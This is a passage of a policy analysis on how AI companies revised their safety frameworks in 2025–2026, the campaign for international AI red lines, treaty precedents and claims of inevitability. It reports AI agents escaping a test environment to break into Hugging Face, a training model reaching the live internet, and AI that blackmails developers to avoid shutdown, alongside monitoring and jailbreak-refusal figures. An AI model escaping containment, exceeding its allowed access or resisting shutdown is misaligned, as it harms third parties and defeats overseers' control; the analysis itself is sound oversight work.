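The argument from ambiguity is weaker than the argument from competition. Under the old policy, as Semafor describes it, the company would stop training a model past the threshold unless it could be certain that the model was safe, so unclear tests would have been a reason to stop. Under version 3.0, unclear tests mostly support continuing to train, because someone must first show that the danger is serious. The difficulty of measuring the danger is a poor reason to shift the burden of proof in that direction.

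Anthropic published four versions of the policy in the first 29 months and five in the next four and a half months, the latest on 8 July 2026. The company's list of versions links to marked-up comparisons for most of the recent changes, but not for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite.

Dropping the pledge did not rule out delays. Late in 2026 the company said that it had delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, and that this had nothing to do with any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But without the pledge, outsiders had less to hold the company to if it decided against a delay.

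### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, scored a model after adding safeguards. The company could deploy the model only if its score was "medium" or lower, and continue developing it only if the score was "high" or lower. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the later rewrite, sums up the old rule for the next level, "critical", as "do not train further".

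In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework. It dropped the low and medium levels and began judging a model's abilities separately from its safeguards, so that a High model could be released if its safeguards were strong enough. It also stopped tracking persuasion, which is why *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) says in its headline that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that it would deal with persuasion through other policies.

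In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

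OpenAI itself judges whether its standard is adequate, but it cannot continue development just by writing one. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a Critical model during development.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post criticizing the changes, noted that the responses to Critical thresholds were "not yet specified". OpenAI acknowledged this, writing that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

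The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's. These conditions offer more protection than an unconditional exemption would, but if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still be more protective.

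### Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a forthcoming model, had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company was pausing only the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements.

A second problem had become public in July. Agents running on other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training had resumed. OpenAI estimated that its new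 monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also said that it needed an approach beyond its current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first of its models at that level.

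The evidence for this was strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions with experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it.

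OpenAI also tested the safeguards itself, in conditions it designed, and published the results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach off-limits targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. About one in twelve attempts to trick Astra still succeeded, which is why OpenAI also relies on monitoring.

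OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It restricted the public version and gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions, with access for other defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that its safeguards might also block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

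### Whether the text required a halt

Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI could reasonably say that the halt clause did not yet apply, because it had found only that Astra might be Critical. The framework requires extra safeguards for a model forecast to reach that level, and OpenAI added some.

By 1 September the clause plainly applied because development was continuing. The largest run had restarted four days earlier, although OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The framework therefore required a halt unless OpenAI had already specified a Critical standard.

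*Path to Astra* has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. It describes protections against two dangers, malicious users and a model that acts without authorisation. OpenAI had also put new security requirements in place before restarting the large run. On a generous reading, all this together is the missing standard. On a stricter reading, it mostly describes what OpenAI had built for Astra and does not set requirements that the next Critical model must meet. If the stricter reading is right, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra and did not.

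None of the three announcements mentions the halt clause. They don't invoke the clause on rivals either, so OpenAI has not claimed that a competitor's conduct justified the release. OpenAI says it met the framework's general test of sufficient safeguards.

OpenAI does not seem to have amended the text. It used the April 2025 definition when it announced that Astra was Critical, although it had expected to update it before any model reached that level. In late September it said it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, and by early December it had apparently not published a revised version. An amendment would at least have shown readers which words had changed and given the company an occasion to explain why.

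### Stricter practice after the release

OpenAI took its strictest measures after another failure. On 20 September a model in training used a misconfigured part of the network to reach the live internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*).

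OpenAI has since held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and now trains frontier models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to use by employees to public release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI said developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The 2025 framework had no requirement that broad. In practice, OpenAI became stricter than its published limits in some respects but did not explain the halt clause.

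California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

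On the same day, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, who will examine its safeguards from inside the company. Apollo will send six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

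### Limits on use at Google and Anthropic

Companies also limit what customers may do with their models. Google and Anthropic both came under pressure to drop such limits and responded differently.

In 2018, after employees protested against a project to analyse drone footage for the US military, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It deleted the list in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. Google now commits to human oversight and to weighing benefits against risks, which replaces a red line with case-by-case judgement.

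Anthropic supplied its models to the US Department of Defense under terms that barred their use for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the department insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The surveillance ban is therefore a red line in the strict sense, while the weapons ban is closer to a revisable threshold that could presumably change as models improve.

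The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. At the end of October 2026 the company was apparently still on the blacklist, although according to a Business Today headline it had expanded its government work through the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Anthropic seems to have kept its bans but lost a large customer.

Anthropic kept these limits on use at about the time it dropped its promise to pause, so cost alone does not explain which limits a company keeps. The company can argue that it would lose influence over how others build AI if it paused, but not if it refused one use. Still, the Pentagon can look for another supplier if Anthropic will not help with surveillance, and the company did not treat that as a reason to give way.

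### Learning or giving way

The companies say these changes reflect what they have learned. Critics say the companies kept the limits only until the limits became a burden, which is the danger of revising them under pressure. Readers can judge a particular change by asking who decided on it, what new evidence there was, whether anyone had advance notice, and whether any limit became tighter.

| Change | Who decided | New evidence | Notice | What became tighter |
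|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google drops its list, February 2025 | Google | None cited about the dangers | With the change | Nothing obvious |
| OpenAI rewrites its framework, April 2025 | OpenAI | Experience of testing models, none yet thought able to cause severe harm | With the change, including a list of revisions | AI self-improvement got its own category |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Anthropic | Thresholds were hard to apply; rivals had made no similar promise | With the change | Public goals, risk reports, outside review |
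| OpenAI releases Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Detailed tests of the model and its safeguards | 25 days between the first warning and the Critical designation | Monitoring and isolation during training |

In all four cases the company made the decision, so Schauer's doubt about rules that a single decision-maker can rewrite applies. That does not make any of the decisions wrong.

Astra's refusal rates and its behaviour in simulations are evidence of how dangerous the model would be after release. If the tests were sound, this is the kind of evidence that led the NIH to relax its rules on recombinant DNA. Anthropic's evidence in February was about the limit itself, which was hard to apply and which rivals had not adopted. Those problems can be a good reason to design a better limit, but they do not show that a model past the threshold is any safer than Anthropic thought in 2023. Google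 gave a reason for wanting to do the work but no evidence that the work had become less dangerous.

The companies consistently gave poor notice of changes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on the day the company announced it, so outsiders could not object beforehand. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. This is useful, but developers can still make a change before explaining it. The act also doesn't address cases like Astra's, where a company keeps its policy's wording and the dispute is over what that wording requires.

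Looking at what companies tightened guards against judging them too harshly. OpenAI spent a fifth of the monitored computing power on monitoring and stopped its best models for 11 days, which a company that only wanted to reduce its obligations would be unlikely to do. Anthropic accepted outside review of its risk reports when it gave up the pause. On the evidence so far, Google's change is the clearest case of a company weakening a limit. Anthropic's change was mostly a weakening too, although the company was open about its reasons and the public got something in return. The Astra decision is harder to judge, because OpenAI had good evidence and took substantial precautions but did not account for its own promise to halt.

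OpenAI now wants the whole industry to share such limits. Around the start of December 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, which would move as confidence in safety techniques grew. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports their argument that common standards would stop careful companies from falling behind. This argument addresses the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge, but InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have.

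They favour using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next words of a text, together with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare, and says the measure misses improvements from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time, but it calculated the figures with internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

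## The campaign for international AI red lines

When OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on AI in late 2026, scientists and campaigners had been asking for them for more than two years. They wanted governments to set the limits, and they wanted some to be outright prohibitions.

### The Beijing statement

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on the gravest risks from AI. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. An AI system should not be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless people have expressly approved this and assisted with it. No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction,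 and none should act to increase its own power unduly. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

The rule against misleading regulators protects the rest, because a model that hides its abilities defeats the tests.

The scientists said developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that a system would not cross a line. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. A country would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. They also asked companies and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

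The scientists said their list was incomplete and promised to add to it at later meetings. They did not define "substantially", "unduly" or "serious", but asked researchers to turn the red lines into tests before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing them. For cyberattacks, that work probably came too late. In September 2026 OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level, close to the ability the scientists wanted to rule out, and no international rule required anyone to respond.

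### What the Global Call asked for

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers now count more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, as did Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Jennifer Doudna and George Church, two scientists from the gene-editing debate, also signed.

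The campaign gives examples of red lines but does not endorse any specific one, leaving the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign, since people who fear autonomous weapons and people who fear self-improving AI could both support it. But the signatures are therefore little evidence of support for any particular ban, and sympathetic governments had no draft rule to adopt.

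In the first six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries. *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports that the same six risk domains came up independently at every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

The repetition across the six workshops is some evidence that officials and researchers in different countries worry about the same things. But the same organisers ran all six workshops, and their published examples of red lines already covered all six domains, so the workshops were not very independent of each other.

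Agreeing on a domain is also much easier than agreeing on a line within it. For mass manipulation, the organisers give the example of a ban on deploying AI systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. Most governments would accept that in principle, but they would then have to decide whether an effective election campaign counts as manipulation.

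The organisers hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would help define them. Their plan was that by the end of the year, either someone would introduce a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries would launch them. Treaty negotiations would therefore only be starting at about the call's deadline for an enforceable agreement.

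### A fixed ban with lists that can grow

To show that such an agreement is possible, the organisers cite earlier treaties, including those on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines and the ozone layer. The treaties on chemical weapons and ozone are the most useful models, because each combines a fixed aim with details that members can revise.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons. The treaty counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, in a type and quantity that fits that purpose. Chlorine is legal for treating drinking water but is a chemical weapon when packed into a bomb. Because the definition depends mainly on purpose, it also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

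The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin. A member may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as research or testing gas masks.

In 2018 somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents to Schedule 1. Russia, which denied any part in the attack, proposed additions of its own. The members adopted both proposals in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020. Poisoning Skripal was already illegal, but listing the agents meant that members had to declare any stocks of them and let inspectors in.

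The organisers point out that international inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. That is a major achievement, but it covers only what governments declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. The ban did not prevent this, though it made the attack clearly unlawful.

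### A partial limit that became a ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, began with partial cuts. Members agreed to freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided to end use of these CFCs by 2000. Two years later they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996, with a longer timetable for developing ones.

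The protocol has an unusually thorough review clause. At least every four years, members must reassess the limits using expert panel reports on the science, environmental effects, available technology and costs. They can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without waiting for every member to ratify the change.

| Treaty | What changes | How members change it | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
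| Chemical Weapons Convention | The ban itself | A special conference at which no member votes against, then ratification | All members |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The lists of chemicals | A recommendation by the treaty's council, if no member objects within 90 days; otherwise a conference decision, by two-thirds if necessary | All members |
| Montreal Protocol | The size and dates of cuts | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote with majorities among both developing and industrial countries | All members |
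| Montreal Protocol | The chemicals covered | An amendment, then ratification | Members that ratify |

Revisable limits can tighten over time, although their opponents often assume they will loosen. The limits on ozone-depleting chemicals tightened because the evidence against CFCs grew stronger and manufacturers developed substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. The Beijing scientists' proposal to make market access depend on meeting a common standard would work in a similar way.

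Scientists could also detect cheating without entering factories. In 2018, researchers who sample the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Inspectors have no equivalent of air sampling for AI, because a company can train a model in a data centre that already runs thousands of other jobs, and a copy of the finished model fits on a few disks. The chemical treaty's purpose test is also hard to apply to AI. A tonne of sarin has almost no innocent use, whereas a model's ability to find software flaws is as useful to people who repair software as to people who attack it.

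The organisers' other precedents are weaker. They list a 2005 UN declaration on human cloning, but it is not binding and 34 countries voted against it. They cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 to show that middle powers can make binding rules while the largest military powers stay out. The treaty led many countries to destroy their mines, but Finland, which faces a threat from Russia, left it in January 2026. Without the United States and China, an AI treaty would not reach most of the companies that build the most advanced models, unless its members refused to buy from anyone who broke the rules.

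### The hard case of self-improvement

The Beijing line against AI that improves itself without human approval is the hardest of the five to define, because software already helps to build better software. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a chip, can make the program that trains an AI model run faster, and automated searches choose a model's training settings. A ban broad enough to cover these uses would stop ordinary engineering, but a narrower one might miss dangerous kinds of self-improvement.

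AI researchers are divided about such a ban. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at the leading AI companies, four had left those companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits. The 40- to 60-minute interviews covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and how governments might respond.

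Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about whether red lines were a good way to deal with it, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. The interviewers had defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments. This is the looser sense of the term, so the doubts concerned thresholds for action as much as permanent bans.

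Only about one in seven of the 182 people invited took part in the study. The interviewers looked for varied opinions rather than a representative sample. One researcher developed the categories alone, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place before the break-ins and escapes of 2026, which may have changed some minds. The study is therefore better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how many hold each view.

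The most important reason came from one participant, a forecasting researcher, who said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. Suppose governments fear a rapid, uncontrollable chain of AI systems, each building a better one. They might first ban AI that "improves itself". Since nobody can test for that, they might instead ban any model that designs and trains a better successor with no human involvement. A company could then obey the rule by having an employee approve each step with a click, and the chain would run almost as fast as before.

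Something like this may already have happened. Anthropic has reportedly said that it has crossed its own threshold for automated research. The company still complies with the Beijing red line as long as its staff approve and assist with each new model.

Other participants worried about enforcement and timing. One, at a leading AI company, thought verifying that companies followed such rules would be "a nightmare". Another said that drawing a line too early could block useful work, while drawing it too late would be useless. A third, who had left a leading company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This may be close to Schauer's view, since a crude rule will misjudge some cases but nobody can argue their way around it.

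A red line would need transparency to work, though Field and colleagues present transparency as a possible alternative to red lines. Of the 20 participants in their study who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can speed up AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected a public release. If the first group is right, a government could not enforce a red line against self-improvement unless companies had to report their internal work. Mandatory reporting is therefore a reasonable first step whether or not one supports red lines.

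### Updating the definition under a stable ban

Advocates reply that the ban can stay fixed while its definitions change. The Beijing scientists planned to extend their list as the technology developed, and the organisers of the Global Call expect scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions. On this view, the rule "no AI may improve itself beyond human control" would be permanent, like the promise never to use chemical weapons, while the tests for it could be revised, like the schedules of chemicals. When companies found a way round one test, the members would add another.

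The current definitions are too vague to update reliably. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that most thresholds for AI are still verbal descriptions. "Meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons names the right concern, but two regulators could apply it to the same model and reach different answers. They also stress that an ability is a source of risk but does not measure the risk itself, which depends on who uses the model and how well the targets are defended.

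One approach they review would state the limit as a probability of harm. A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how it could combine a fixed ban with a movable test. Suppose governments forbid releasing any model that creates more than a 1% chance a year of a successful attack on a national power grid. Experts estimate a 50% chance that a capable group will try, a 20% chance that the model will get it into the control system, and a 10% chance that the operators will then fail to stop it. The risk is

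0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01,

so the model is exactly at the limit. A stronger model that gets attackers in 40% of the time doubles the risk to 2% and breaks the rule. If the operators improve their defences and fail only 5% of the time, the stronger model is back at 1%. The ban has not changed, but the test score that breaks it has risen from 20% to 40%.

Each estimate in such a calculation is open to argument, and a company that wants to release a model will argue for the lower figures. The method also handles self-improvement worst, although that is the case that most needs a precise definition. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading up to it. In its standard form, such a network cannot represent a loop in which an outcome feeds back into its own cause, as happens in self-improvement when a better model builds a better model.

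The advocates' answer works better for weapons and hacking, where experts agree on clear examples of what they want to prevent. Even there, someone has to update the definitions quickly. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added substances to its lists 22 years after it came into force. An AI treaty would do better to copy the Montreal Protocol on ozone, whose members have expert reviews on a fixed schedule and can pass changes by a vote that binds all of them.

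### What governments agreed in 2026

In the first notable official appeal of the autumn, on 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked the countries that host AI development or supply it to agree on red lines. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his view that AI that "escapes its testing environment" or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off is "too powerful". Red lines based on such behaviour would be easy for anyone to understand, but a system would cross them only after it had become dangerous.

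Two weeks later the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first 22 signatories represented the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not among them.

The leaders wanted companies to adopt safety protocols that included mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also suggested that UN members "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they did not name any thresholds. They wrote that AI must remain under human control, but did not propose any prohibition to ensure this.

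The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The United States was more willing to deal directly with China. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. This is the clearest red line the two countries share, and probably an easy one to accept, since neither seems to want a machine to make that decision.

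Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China moving apart in mid-2026. By September, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Axios reported after the meeting that they had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", and the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it does not prohibit either country from building anything.

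On 9 November President Macron of France gathered about 50 political leaders, researchers and company heads, many by video link, for a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the ten companies that also signed. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into four months earlier, was another signatory.

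The US treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The leaders of Britain and Japan also joined the discussion but are not listed as signatories. The European Union, which makes AI law for three of the six governments, had no official representative at the meeting, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

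The companies promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to have ways of shutting them down. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) adds that the signatories will publish evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive details, and that governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. The shutdown promise comes closest to a red line, since one of the Global Call's examples would forbid developing any system that people cannot switch off at once. However, the Paris signatories did not promise to abandon a model if its shutdown mechanism failed.

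The French presidency's announcement gave neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that he did not object to the declaration's contents but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". His criticism is fair on enforcement, but comparable public test results would help outsiders judge later whether a company had crossed a line, and enforcement would require that information.

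### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for longer than any of the campaign's other five domains, with more than a decade of UN talks in Geneva. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations towards an agreement to start by 2026. Before a week-long conference that November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting them. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for binding rules within a year, including a ban on using autonomous weapons against people.

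The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to talk for two more years. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries will "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed for such rules, while arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Conference decisions require every member's agreement, so a few states could block the majority.

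Meanwhile the weapons are spreading. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, many drones use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to a target. Armies that depend on a weapon are unlikely to give it up, so each year of delay makes a ban harder to agree on, much as Collingridge would have predicted.

Supporters of a ban could leave the consensus forum and write a treaty among themselves, as governments did with landmines in 1997. They would get clear rules sooner, but the states that make most of the weapons would probably not join. Those states' objections also weaken the Global Call's argument that red lines are the lowest common denominator on which rivals can agree. In 2026 governments found it much easier to agree on testing models and reporting incidents than on forbidding anything.

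### Whether the deadline is being met

By early December 2026 the campaign was not on track to meet its deadline. Governments had not reached an international agreement on AI red lines, and no draft with enforcement mechanisms was close to adoption. The organisers had apparently not achieved their more modest aim either, which was a resolution or ministerial statement that would open negotiations by the end of the year. The September appeal came closest, but it asked UN members only to explore a new institution.

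The deadline was always ambitious, because it left only fifteen months to agree on a list of prohibitions that the campaign itself had not written. Governments negotiated the chemical weapons treaty for more than ten years before they opened it for signature. The ozone protocol was unusually quick, but it followed a framework treaty signed two years earlier, and its first limits were only partial. The organisers chose the date because they thought waiting would leave less room to act, and events in 2026 gave this view some support. On 24 November the UN's own date also moved back when Guterres called for AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

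American companies have agreed with the White House on some firm dates that fall within weeks. At a meeting on 3 December, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes the White House statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, and the companies are to supply the standards themselves.

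## Claims of inevitability: how they end debate and how to test them

Campaigners for AI red lines ask governments to refuse something, which makes sense only if refusal is possible. Many officials and executives reply that the technology is coming anyway. They may mean that technology follows its own course, that others will go ahead if we stop, that the change has already begun, or that it will come eventually. Each of these may be true in a particular case, but concluding from any of them that we should discuss only how to proceed requires a further assumption, which people rarely state.

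### "Technology follows its own course"

Historians and sociologists call this view technological determinism. *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), edited by Merritt Roe Smith and Leo Marx, distinguishes a hard version, in which technology itself drives social change, from a soft one, in which it is one strong influence among economic, political and cultural ones. The soft version is difficult to deny because, as Daniel Chandler points out in his guide for Aberystwyth University, any large enough technological change will probably change society somehow. But soft determinism is no reason to stop debating whether to develop a technology, because the other influences include laws and votes.

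People still make something close to the hard claim about AI. Cosmos Institute disputes an argument that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physics and economic incentives. According to this argument, companies will certainly build AI agents that replace whole jobs because they will be so useful, and the only real choice is whether to hasten them or wait for others to build them. But if a company can hasten the agents' arrival, the date depends on what people do, and others may be able to delay it. The date matters to a worker who retires in ten years, or to a government that needs five years to prepare.

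A weaker claim has better evidence, that once the parts of an invention exist, somebody will soon combine them. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. But other useful inventions were long delayed. People had woven cloth for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, according to the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

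Competition is the most plausible reason technology would follow a fixed course. If a weapon is decisive, states that ignore it may lose wars to states that adopt it, until most surviving states have it. This reasoning explains whole systems of states over centuries better than it explains one country in one decade. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Japan succeeded in modernising its state in the late nineteenth century while China failed, though foreign powers threatened both. China later suffered badly for its failure, as a determinist would expect, but the threat had not forced it to adapt.

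The sociologist Sally Wyatt, in *Technological Determinism is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism*, separates the determinism that scholars use to explain history from the kind that people use to justify their decisions, as when an employer blames new machines for job cuts that managers chose. Shoshana Zuboff, in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), uses "inevitabilism" for the rhetoric of executives who describe a world of constantly connected devices as certain. She argues that they are hiding the fact that particular companies want that world and would profit from it. Dotson (2015) extends the criticism to "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not have to ask for approval first.

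A forecast can be true even if the forecaster has a stake in the outcome, and people with no stake also claim that a technology is inevitable. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds a determinist assumption in a video by US senator Bernie Sanders, who warned in October 2025 that AI could wipe out the working class. If AI is coming regardless, as this assumption implies, even its critics can only ask for guardrails.

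### "If we stop, others will not"

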